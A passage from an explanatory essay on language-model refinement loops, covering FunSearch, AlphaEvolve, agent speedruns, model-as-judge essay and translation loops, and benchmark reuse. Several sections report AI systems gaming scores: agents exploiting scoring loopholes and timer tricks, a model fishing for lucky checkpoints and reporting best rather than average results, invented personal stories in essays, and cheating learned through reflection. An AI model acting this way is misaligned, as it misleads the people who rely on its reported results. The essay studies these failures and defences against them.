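3. A fixed routine goes through the lists from highest to lowest priority and adds each one unless that would break the rule. The score is the number of lists collected.
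4. If the new function ran without errors, FunSearch stores it with its score, and later prompts may include it.

The store consists of several separate populations, or *islands*. FunSearch periodically clears the islands with the lowest-scoring programs and restarts them with better ones from other islands, so that the whole search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2024) report in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that this loop found a collection of 512 lists in only 4 of 140 runs. The routine builds only collections that obey the rule, so a higher score always means a better answer, and the loop has no scoring error to exploit.

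FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that contains the current program, several earlier ones and their scores. The model replies with passages from the current program and their replacements. In one example, it adds some layers to an image classifier and replaces a standard training method with a close variant. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from the model, while FunSearch used millions.

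Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, 49, came from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) soon removed the need for complex numbers.

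Novikov and colleagues print all 15 successive edits behind one of the matrix multiplication programs that AlphaEvolve improved. Among other things, the edits made the starting values smaller, added a little random noise during the search and penalised numbers that were far from a whole or half number. An engineer who worked on such programs could have suggested any of these, but together they led to results that specialists had not reached. Most of AlphaEvolve's thousands of proposals were dead ends and do not appear in the final program.

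The number of edits also understates how much selection took place. For many of the mathematical problems, each candidate was a search program that received the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. The language model's refinement loop therefore contained a second, much faster loop that ran without a language model.

### Volume or inheritance?

A system that tries two million programs might succeed only because it tries so many. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same number of tries without showing it any of its earlier programs.

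Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested FunSearch with and without earlier programs in the prompt, on a task related to cap sets in which the largest possible collection has 3,003 members. They ran each version five times and let it generate up to about 2.5 million programs. The full system found a complete collection in two of its five runs, and the version without earlier programs found none. That difference could easily be chance, but the average collection was also smaller without earlier programs, and the researchers judged removing them one of the two most damaging changes they made. By the best-of-*n* formula, 2.5 million independent drafts allow at most 13.7 nats of selection, which was evidently too little to find a complete collection in these runs.

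They also kept the store and the selection but replaced the language model with random changes to the code. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 members short. Building on earlier programs without sensible proposals therefore stalled too, although the random changes did better than the researchers had expected.

Building on earlier programs can help even when the model makes very few proposals. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each run used 64 proposals from the same model. Prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals. The evolutionary versions used 16 proposals for new programs and the other 48 for twelve rounds of four revisions, and they kept improving.

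Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) provide the strongest contrary evidence in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They gave three methods $20 each on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One sampled programs independently and kept the best. Another showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores. The third was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system similar to AlphaEvolve. The table gives the results for the five problems where a higher number is better.

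| Problem | Independent programs | Random earlier programs in prompt | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve (probably a much larger budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
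| Circle packing | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the version with random earlier programs did so on six. The comparison is rough, because Gideoni and colleagues had the resources for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. But it gives no sign that choosing parents by score helped much at this budget.

Part of the reason may be that, in many of these nine problems, a single program can run its own numerical search for a good answer. A model that writes such a program in one go has produced a refinement loop, even if nobody revises the program. In FunSearch the model could write only a formula for priorities, so any gradual improvement had to come from the outer loop. Another part may be that Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes far better first drafts than FunSearch's small models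 did, and a better first draft leaves less for inheritance to add.

With GPT-4, the benefit of revision depended on which program was revised. Tang, Hu and colleagues note in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* that simple ways of refining programs had barely beaten generating new ones. Their method usually revises programs that pass many tests, but turns to others when repeated revisions fail. It typically needed 1.5 to 5 times fewer calls to the model than the alternatives, including a greedy rule that always revised the highest-scoring program. It also solved modestly more problems on the hardest tasks. Ana's loop is similarly greedy because she always works from Rita's latest favourite.

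A single line of descent seems to be a weak design more generally. In tests of *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open system, prompts that drew only on a program's own history never beat AlphaEvolve's results, but prompts that instead showed two or three other successful programs did. Like the maize breeders, these systems can combine improvements that arose separately.

### Where the rounds stop paying

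Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured how the benefit of further rounds runs out. They ran each of three evolutionary systems, all using GPT-5 mini, 40 times on each of several tasks. Every run lasted 200 rounds, with one proposal per round.

One task was to schedule work for computers that serve language models. A typical run of a system called EvoX reached a score of 26.254, and the best of its 40 runs reached 26.256. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, also ended at 26.256. Together they had made 16,000 proposals. But a third system, AdaEvolve, found a program that scored 26.788. The other two had very probably stopped at a local optimum, and restarting 39 times led them back to it.

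For a fixed number of proposals, the best split between the number of runs and the rounds in each run varied widely. With about 800 proposals on the scheduling task, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Nobody can yet predict the best split without trying many. A designer who capped the number of rounds for safety would have similar trouble choosing the cap, because the point where more rounds stop helping depends on the system and the task.

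Improvement tends to come in jumps separated by long flat stretches. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), a program that predicts properties of molecules started with a score of 0.791. A loop that relied only on the model's existing knowledge reached 0.797 in its first generation and never improved on that. When the system could also look up published research, it reached 0.815 by the fifth generation. New information may therefore lead to further improvement, so a flat stretch doesn't prove that the loop has reached its limit.

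Changing what each edit can reach has a similar effect. *CVEvolve* (2026) tested systems on the analysis of scientific images, running OpenEvolve for 500 rounds and ERA for 300, by which point both had levelled off. OpenEvolve's best program had an error of 0.20. The CVEvolve system, which lets the model inspect the data and try out code before committing to an edit, reached 0.11. On images held back from the search, the errors were 0.23 and 0.12, so hundreds of rounds against the same test images had made the results look only slightly better than they were.

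The largest gains can come from changes the loop isn't allowed to make. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three of Gideoni and colleagues' methods lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. A hint can matter as much. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. According to Gideoni and colleagues, that team found that mentioning a relevant theorem could decide whether the search improved a bound or got stuck.

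Loops also stall because the proposals are too alike. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave FunSearch a single island, it found large collections in all five runs but never a complete one. *POLCA* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how noisy scores make this worse. The model responds to chance differences and produces many near-copies, each of which needs its own tests. Their system rejects a new proposal before testing if it is too similar in meaning to those already stored. On four sets of tasks, it improved faster than OpenEvolve and ended with higher scores.

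Noise can also make a loop look successful when it has gained nothing. Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for *scaffolds*, fixed sequences of calls to a language model that together solve mathematics problems. The searches scored each scaffold on three passes through the problems. When the researchers scored the winners ten times, every winner's accuracy fell, because the searches had mostly picked scaffolds that scored well by chance. On new problems, all the winners did worse than asking the model the same question five or ten times and taking the most common answer.

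### Agents that run their own experiments

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the model writes each edit in one go and can't test it first. The University of Virginia's *Module: Coding Agents* contrasts this with AVO, a system NVIDIA introduced in March 2026, in which a full coding agent makes each edit. The agent can run the code, find out why it is slow and try again before submitting anything, so one edit may contain its own refinement loop.

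A popular test for such agents is the nanoGPT speedrun, where the goal is to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in as few training steps as possible. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The better agent got the number of steps down to 2,930, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline at the time.

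By August 2026, people had cut the figure to 2,600 steps. That month, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs with 18 models. This time the agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut that to 3,010 after a day and 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. About half of that progress came after the first day.

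The agents adjusted known ingredients, such as how fast the learning rate falls, and none invented a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found similar ingredients, but the best agents were better at making small gains add up. They repeated borderline tests before discarding an idea, and after each improvement they checked whether the older parts of the recipe still helped. Ideas that had failed earlier sometimes worked once the rest of the recipe had changed. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful individually but helped together, which is one way to escape a local optimum.

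TTT-Discover, a different kind of search that keeps training the model as it works, shows a similar pattern. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* reports that in January 2026 TTT-Discover produced code for a step in protein-structure prediction that performed over 15% better than the best human versions. The engineers who had set the task found that the code's strategy was similar to that of the best human entries, but better executed.

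The outcome was very different when the task called for a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a way of training language models that would match a recent human method. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, worth thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen the human method. Sol achieved 15% of its gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but it had seen the human method in training and still didn't match it.

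Computing power doesn't explain the contrast. Fable 5's speedrun used eight GPUs for 8.7 days, or at most about 1,700 GPU-hours. The speedrun rewards many small adjustments, and each gets a fairly clear score. The Epoch task needed a proposal that the models seldom or never made, so there was little or nothing useful to select. But one task of each kind is weak evidence for a general rule, and AlphaEvolve's mathematical results show that ordinary edits can sometimes add up to something new.

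### Loopholes in the scoring program

When a language model repeatedly edits programs and another program scores them, higher scores have so far mostly meant better programs, though some of the gains were luck. If the scoring program has a loophole, the same process finds that too.

Oved and colleagues found a loophole in a task where programs had to schedule 100 database transactions to finish as early as possible. The check confirmed that no transaction appeared twice in a schedule, but not that all 100 were there. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. It scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended this way. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 transactions in one of three workloads and completed the other two, which raised its score to 4,973. The best program that scheduled every transaction, from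 EvoX, scored 4,386.

These scores suggest a gradual path from legitimate programs to absurd ones. Leaving out one transaction is an ordinary bug, and on this task each omission tends to shorten the schedule slightly and raise the score. A reviewer who saw only one of those edits would probably think it was a mistake. AdaEvolve's scores stopped rising after 40 rounds, so the exploit needed at most 40 edits.

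The loophole also distorted the comparison between systems. AdaEvolve had the highest average score on this task, at 4,766. If both runs that used the loophole scored about 21,000, its other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, the lowest of the three systems.

In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, the company Fulcrum describes finding several loopholes at once. Agents had to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as quickly as possible. By the end, the scoring program measured Fable 5's improvement on the best known time as 22.0%. Fulcrum then took the best solution, removed everything that exploited the timing, and ran it 200 times. The real improvement was 7.6%, which was still a record. It came from training on smaller images at first, a familiar technique that nobody had published for this benchmark.

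The exploits differed in how suspicious they would have looked:

- Fable 5 moved the preparation of the training images to before the clock started. Programmers prepare data in advance all the time, and the model listed this openly among its techniques.
- It had the program wait for 60 seconds before the timed part so that the processor could cool down, which saved about 9 milliseconds. Anyone who knew which part the clock covered would have found this odd.
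- It resubmitted almost identical programs in the hope of landing on a faster machine. Each submission was harmless, but one run kept this up for about 60 rounds.

If the machines' speeds followed a bell curve, the best of 60 tries would be about 2.3 standard deviations faster than average, even with no change to the training. Only someone who looked at the whole series would notice the problem.

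The order of events fits the earlier suggestion that real gains run out before scoring errors do. In many cases, Fable 5 finished what it described as its genuine improvements and reported that the work was complete. The surrounding software then automatically told it to keep improving the score, and the exploits began. In the run with the best result, this happened after about half the budget had been used.

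Both models in Epoch's test also exploited luck. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Repeating an experiment is normally good practice, so each step looked ordinary here too, but the models were wrong to report the best result instead of the average.

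Prime Intellect had seen agents do much the same in earlier speedruns, taking extra samples until a result passed the statistical test. For the August runs, it required eight training runs on fixed random seeds for every claimed record and judged the average of all eight with a program that the agents couldn't change. A separate model checked every run hourly and found no cheating in hundreds of reports. A worthless recipe still has about a one in a thousand chance of passing the new test by luck, so an agent that submitted a hundred of them with independent errors would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one through.

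## What happens when a fallible judge scores the edits?

A program can check whether a schedule includes every transaction, but to judge a college essay or an itinerary for a week in Portugal, someone has to read it and form an opinion. Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge, and sometimes the same model also writes the drafts.

### Five rounds of essay editing

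*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested such a loop on 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model scored an essay from 1 to 10 and wrote comments, and another copy rewrote it. Each essay went through five rewrites per run. One run used GPT-3.5 in both roles, and the other used GPT-4. Neither model received any training during the rewrites. The researchers paid 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the drafts by the same criteria. Three people graded each draft, and nobody saw two drafts of the same essay.

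GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rewrites, GPT-3.5's scores climbed and levelled off well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores for grammar and punctuation kept rising. On every other criterion, the human scores either stopped rising after the first rewrite or dropped over the last few.

One applicant's essay described starting a choral speaking team whose members didn't come to practice. It ended with a joke about having forgotten to mention that the team came in the top three. GPT-3.5 added a paragraph on what the experience had taught the applicant about leadership, then another, and cut the joke in the fourth rewrite. The judge's total score across five criteria was 29 out of 50 for the original, 38 for the first rewrite and 43 for the second. The third rewrite left the second unchanged, but the judge gave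 it 40.

When the judge asked for personal examples in an essay about happiness, GPT-4 invented a lonely semester "during my college years", even though the essay was supposed to be by someone applying to college. In the next rewrite, it invented a friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. The judge praised both stories. A human grader who saw only one draft could not have known they were false, so even the human scores may have been too high.

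Overall, though, the gap was smaller with GPT-4. Human scores lagged behind the model's in the middle rounds but were rising towards the end.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each copy of GPT-3.5 could see. When the writer and the judge both saw one round, a gap opened between the judge's scores and the human ones, and when both saw three, it was wider. When one saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suspected that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. But when a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 scored a single essay without seeing the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. This suggests that much of the error came from judging the final drafts at the end of a long exchange, and that the drafts were not adversarial inputs in the usual sense.

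This loop produced one draft per round and kept it whatever its score. By the best-of-*n* formula, its selection pressure was zero. Something other than selection must have opened the gap, and there are three main explanations for such gaps in general:

- **Selection:** the loop keeps the drafts that the judge overrates.
- **Feedback:** the writer learns from the judge's comments what the judge likes, and supplies it.
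- **Decay:** each rewrite damages the text a little, whatever anyone has said about it, and the judge doesn't notice.

### What a comment can do

Suppose Ana puts a lighthouse into one revision in fifty. If Rita picks the best of three revisions without comment, she can make a lighthouse at most three times as likely in that round. If she writes "more lighthouses, please", Ana will include one every time, which is fifty times as often. The earlier ceilings on selection assumed that the generator gets no feedback on why a candidate won. Once the judge explains its scores, capping the number of candidates per round no longer limits how far a round can move the plan, even if the cap is one.

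Models follow written feedback. In *Feedback Descent* (2025), a language model designed molecules using written feedback on earlier attempts. A judge then compared each new molecule with the real feedback and a scrambled version, and found the real feedback a better match in 81% of 400 comparisons.

Feedback can also lead a model to strategies that it would hardly ever try unprompted. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models tasks on which they could score well only by cheating. After a low score, the model reflected on how to do better and tried again. Without any training, the models found ways to cheat that they rarely or never found in single attempts. The smallest model had found none in thousands of independent tries. The more capable models cheated more often and needed fewer rounds. But on the most extreme task, reflection alone led neither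 of the two models tested to cheat.

*Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways feedback can do harm, by leading a model to revise either its output, such as a tweet, or its policy, meaning its general way of acting. When a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement, the tweets also became more toxic. Unlike in the essay case, the judge may have been right about engagement, but nobody was scoring toxicity, just as the maize breeders measured oil and not starch.

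A change of policy can do more damage, because it affects every later output. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a program that revised the standing instructions of a model that looks for defects and explains its findings. One revision had the model use vocabulary the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar revision, which began every explanation with a stock preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. It broke no rule, and a reviewer might have taken it for a change of house style.

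### Selection without comments

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) has the cleanest evidence on selection. A small language model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then judged its own programs without running them. It received no comments and revised nothing. Zhou checked the programs with hidden tests. When the judge saw one program per problem, it approved about 47% of these programs, and 27% of them all worked. When it could pick its favourite of 16, it approved about 88% of its picks, but only 29% of the picks worked.

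Picking the best of 16 applies at most 1.8 nats of selection, far less than most of the loops in earlier sections. It still made the judge's approval almost worthless, because this judge accepted about 45% of wrong programs. Considering only a few plans protects against the rare errors that worried Armstrong and Turner, but this judge errs so often that even a handful of candidates will include some that it wrongly accepts.

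However, the programs got no worse. The judge's choice was about as good as a random pick, as you would expect if its preferences were almost unrelated to whether a program worked.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in Yoruba-to-English translation. Three openly available models each scored their own translations from −25 to 0, where 0 means no errors, and picked the best. The smallest, LLaMA2-7B, overrated a single translation by 8.75 points on average, and its favourite of 32 by 20.9. The other two also overrated their favourite of 32 more than a single translation.

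In a full refinement loop of ten rounds, each model commented on its own translation, revised it, and kept the revision only if it scored it higher than the previous version. One graduate student scored 50 translations per model before the first round and after the last and found no measurable improvement, although the models' own scores rose. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 at the end, and Google's Gemini by 9.6 and then 17.6.

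In one example, the original sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes and no longer did. GPT-4 translated it as four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes, and scored its translation −11, as did the human evaluation. Two revisions later, the translation called the rats "non-diabetic" but still said they had developed diabetes, and it had replaced "added" with "elaborated". The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 gave the translation a perfect 0.

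### When rewriting itself does the damage

Repeated rewriting can harm a text even when no one scores the edits. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had models revise ideas, programs and mathematical solutions over 12 turns. After the first few turns, vague requests to improve the work often achieved nothing or turned correct answers into wrong ones. Requests for a specific quality, such as novelty or speed, reliably changed that quality.

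A judge can prevent some of this decay, even if it makes mistakes. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared two loops in which a model revised its answers. One kept every revision, and the other stopped as soon as the model judged the old answer better than the new one. The fifth revision beat the second 33% of the time without this stopping rule and 81% of the time with it. But GPT-4 decided which answer was better, so these figures may partly reflect preferences that GPT-4 shares with the model in the loop. The loop's judge also became less reliable as the drafts improved. When the researchers repeated its comparisons, it always chose the first revision over the original, but its choices at the end of the chain were close to random.

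Decay is harder to separate from the other explanations when the writer and the judge are the same model. Xu and colleagues asked three models to paraphrase 100 translations from a separate translation system, without trying to improve them. The quality fell, but the models judged the paraphrases to be improvements, apparently because they preferred text in their own style.

Ana's habit of putting a beach back protected the plan because it countered Rita's mistakes. If a model judges its own rewrites, it may overrate the typical style they drift toward. The restoring pull would then add to the judge's error instead of countering it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result with newer models. After a model had rewritten a set of research papers once, AI reviewers raised more scores than they lowered, and the papers had become more alike.

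### An experiment that would separate the three

Researchers could measure how much each explanation contributes by running four versions of the same loop. All four would start with the same essays, and the writer would produce two revisions per round. Human readers would then grade the results without knowing which version they came from.

| The writer sees | The loop keeps | What could open a gap |
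|---|---|---|
| The judge's comments | The higher-scored draft | Feedback, selection and decay |
| The judge's comments | A draft at random | Feedback and decay |
| Only a request to revise | The higher-scored draft | Selection and decay |
| Only a request to revise | A draft at random | Decay |

If the gap were as wide in the last version as in the first, decay would be enough to explain it. The difference between the second version and the last would show the effect of feedback, and the difference between the third and the last would show the effect of selection. Swapping comments between essays, as in a scrambled-feedback test, would not be enough, because a judge that asks almost every applicant for more depth and personal detail would reveal its preferences even in comments on someone else's essay. A fresh copy of the judge should also score every final draft, because Pan and colleagues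 found that the conversation could inflate the scores.

Nobody appears to have run all four versions with human readers. Pan and colleagues ran something close to the second version, since their writer saw comments and the loop ignored the scores, but they had no comparison. Xu and colleagues came closest, testing three loops on one translation task: one with both comments and selection, one with selection but no comments, and one that paraphrased with neither. Each loop made the models overrate their own work more. But the tests differed in too many other ways to show which effect was largest, and most used an automatic measure of quality instead of human readers.

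*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) compares revision guided by a judge with having the same judge choose from an equal number of independent answers. This controls for the benefit of simply producing more drafts. By that standard, the judges' written comments did not help overall.

A more direct way to control for the judge's errors is to replace it with a judge that is always right. Zhou did this while training a small model on school mathematics. When the model's own judgments were the reward, its approval of its answers rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% of them were correct. In a matching run that rewarded only correct answers, approval hardly changed and accuracy rose slightly. So the judge's errors caused the inflation, not the training method. However, this experiment changed the model itself, which refining a single draft does not do.

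### Worse, but not extreme

The damage took far less searching than the blind attack on image classifiers. Pan's essays went through five rewrites, with one draft per rewrite. Xu's translations went through ten rounds, and Zhou's programs went through one round of selection from 16 candidates.

Most of the change in score also came early. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), an editor's scores for a story rose every round, with the largest gain after the first revision. In *HLER* (2026), AI-written economics papers averaged 4.8 out of 10 at first, 5.9 after one revision and 6.3 at the end, and most had stopped improving after two or three rounds. The reviewer's marks for clarity rose by 2.1 points and those for novelty by only 0.3. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024), however, models often gave their revised answers lower scores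 than the originals on some tasks, such as inventing acronyms.

None of these drafts became extreme in the way the fooling images did. The essays grew wordy and repetitive, the translations kept their mistakes, and the invented friend was at least believable. One reason may be that the scores have a maximum. Once GPT-4 had given its translation about diabetic rats a perfect 0, it could not score any other version higher. A judge that compared drafts in pairs would have no such limit. Another possible reason is that the writer can produce only what a language model would normally write, so it may run out of new ways to raise its score.

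These results don't show that longer loops are safe. The loops stopped after a dozen rounds at most, which in the restoring-pull model is too early to tell which loop will go farther. The early levelling-off is bad for someone who wants a good essay, because the text may already be getting worse by the fifth round. It is only mildly reassuring to someone who fears extreme plans, since no one has had people grade what such a loop produces after a thousand rounds.

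### Does the gap still open?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now far behind the best models. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) is the most direct update. It used a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B, to review and edit each of 984 research papers ten times. It also had the model review the unedited papers again to measure how much its scores vary by chance.

| Edits the model could make | Papers that scored higher | Papers that scored lower |
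|---|---|---|
| None (the same paper, reviewed again) | 27% | 28% |
| Superficial changes only | 36% | 22% |
| Anything, including invented results | 36% | 28% |

Ten rounds of superficial edits raised scores by more than chance would explain, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Allowing the model to invent results did not raise scores further, perhaps because it seldom did so, or because the invented results made the papers inconsistent and the reviewer noticed.

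*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that rejected papers gained 0.30 to 0.36 points on average after one revision based on AI reviews. But some of those papers had probably been rejected because of an unluckily low score, and their scores would have tended to rise on a second review even without changes. Scoring unedited papers a second time helps separate this effect from the effect of the revision.

Hatzel and colleagues point out that nobody had human reviewers grade the edited papers, so their result shows that the judge's scores still rise, but not whether the papers improved, got worse or stayed the same. Zhou's 2026 results show a large gap between the judge's scores and actual correctness, but on tasks with checkable answers and with models much smaller than the leading ones. Nobody has yet repeated the human grading in Pan's experiment for open-ended writing by the strongest current models.

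Evidence on newer judges gives some reason to expect a gap. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a model and human reviewers compared 30 pairs of texts. They agreed on which text was better written, or that neither was, in only 40% of cases. Yet the model's choice stayed the same 83% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the texts. Its disagreements with people were therefore mostly stable, so repeated rounds of edits could build on them.

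More capable judges seem to do better. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), four models compared writing by human experts with writing by a strong language model. The weakest judge preferred the model's stories and encyclopedia articles, while the other three preferred the experts'. Xu and colleagues saw a similar trend in LLaMA2. The two smaller versions increasingly overrated their own translations as the rounds continued, but the largest version's overrating levelled off after the fifth round. But greater capability may also help the writer. In McKee-Reid's experiments, the more capable models were the quickest to find ways to cheat.

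### Better judges

Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Zhou took wrong answers that a model had learned to write during training and showed them to judges from three different model families. Even when all three had to approve, 55% of the wrong answers passed. The judges had similar weaknesses because each assessed how plausible an answer looked.

Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging worked much better than just telling it to recompute the answer. On school mathematics, a judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute, and 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. The judge must be able to solve the problem, though. On the programming task, this rule reduced the gap for a mid-sized judge from 38 percentage points to 23, but slightly increased it for the smallest judge, whose own solutions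 were mostly wrong.

Accurate information from outside the loop also helps. In Xu's experiment, translations improved steadily when a program with access to a correct translation gave the models the location and severity of their errors, but not the corrections. In the example with the rats, GPT-4's translation after two revisions described four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic, and the human score rose from −11 to −1. Following feedback closely therefore helps when the feedback is right.

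Essays and travel plans have no single correct answer to compare with. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) proposes breaking a vague goal into specific requirements and having the judge check each one. The creative-writing comparison gives this some support, because the model agreed with people more often about whether a text followed its instructions than about how good it was. Rita could do the same by writing down what a good week for her parents needs before she reads Ana's next draft. This would help if she thought of the stairs while making the list, but otherwise she would keep approving clifftop chapels because they met every requirement she had listed.

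## Why has repeated tuning on shared test sets done so little damage?

Machine-learning researchers have refined their models in a loop for decades. They change something ordinary in how they train a model, check the result on a standard test set, keep the change if the score rises, and publish it for others to build on. Thousands of people have shared the same few test sets. A test set is only a sample, so its scores contain errors that years of selection could have exploited. When researchers later checked with fresh data, they found that nearly all of the progress was real, which is the best evidence against the repetition objection.

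### What reuse can do in theory

Suppose a test set has *m* examples. A model's score on them differs by chance from its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an endless supply of similar examples. If researchers fix *k* models before they see any scores, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most

2*k* · e^(−2ε²*m*).

Setting this to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40*k*)/(2*m*)), so the error grows like √(log *k* / *m*). With 10,000 examples, there is at least a 95% chance that a single model's score is within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. For the same chance that all the scores are within the margin, the margin is 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million.

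The formula no longer applies if researchers use earlier scores to choose later models, a situation studied in *adaptive data analysis*. If researchers see the exact score every time, the error can grow much faster, like √(*k*/*m*). Going from 1,000 models to 100,000 would then multiply the error by ten, unless the score reached its maximum first.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack that achieves this growth. Imagine a competition with 10,000 yes-or-no questions. A contestant who has not read any of them can do the following:

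1. Submit 1,000 lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

The kept lists are right about 50.4% of the time on average, so each contains a little information about the hidden answers. The majority vote combines this information and scores about 57%, while the best of the 1,000 random lists would score only about 51.6%. With 10,000 random lists, the vote would reach about 71%. On any other questions, the contestant would still be right only about half the time.

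A refinement loop does even better. As with the 100-bit string, the contestant could start with one random list and change one answer at a time, keeping only the changes that raise the score. After trying 10,000 changes, the contestant would have every answer right. A long series of small comparisons can therefore ruin a test set, at least when the candidates are bare lists of answers.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one point and 10,000 questions, a contestant needs a hundred more right answers than the previous best to see a new score, so changing a single answer has no visible effect. The error then grows with the logarithm of *k* instead of its square root, however the contestant chooses submissions. The protection is weaker with small test sets. *Reducing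 overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a stepwise attack that can badly overfit the Ladder on such sets, because each new best score still reveals something about the hidden answers.

### New photographs for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had been tuning on for almost ten years. They took new photographs from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Then they tested models from a decade of research, some of which appear below.

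| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | An early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | A method older than these networks | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
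| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Chance alone could not explain drops this large, but the models' ranking barely changed.

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets, even though they came after the most tuning. If overfitting had caused the drops, they should have lost the most. Each point of progress on the original test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet one. This doesn't rule out overfitting entirely, since harder photographs leave more room for improvement and could hide a small effect. Recht and colleagues also point out that overfitting might have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, which would leave the rankings unchanged.

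Most of the ImageNet drop seems to come from the choice of photographs. The researchers asked online workers whether each photograph showed the object named in its label, then built three versions of the new test set, all with correct labels. In the version closest to the original, an average of 73% of workers said yes to each photograph, and the models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original. When the average was 85%, the models scored 3.2 points lower, and when it was 93%, they scored 2.1 points higher.

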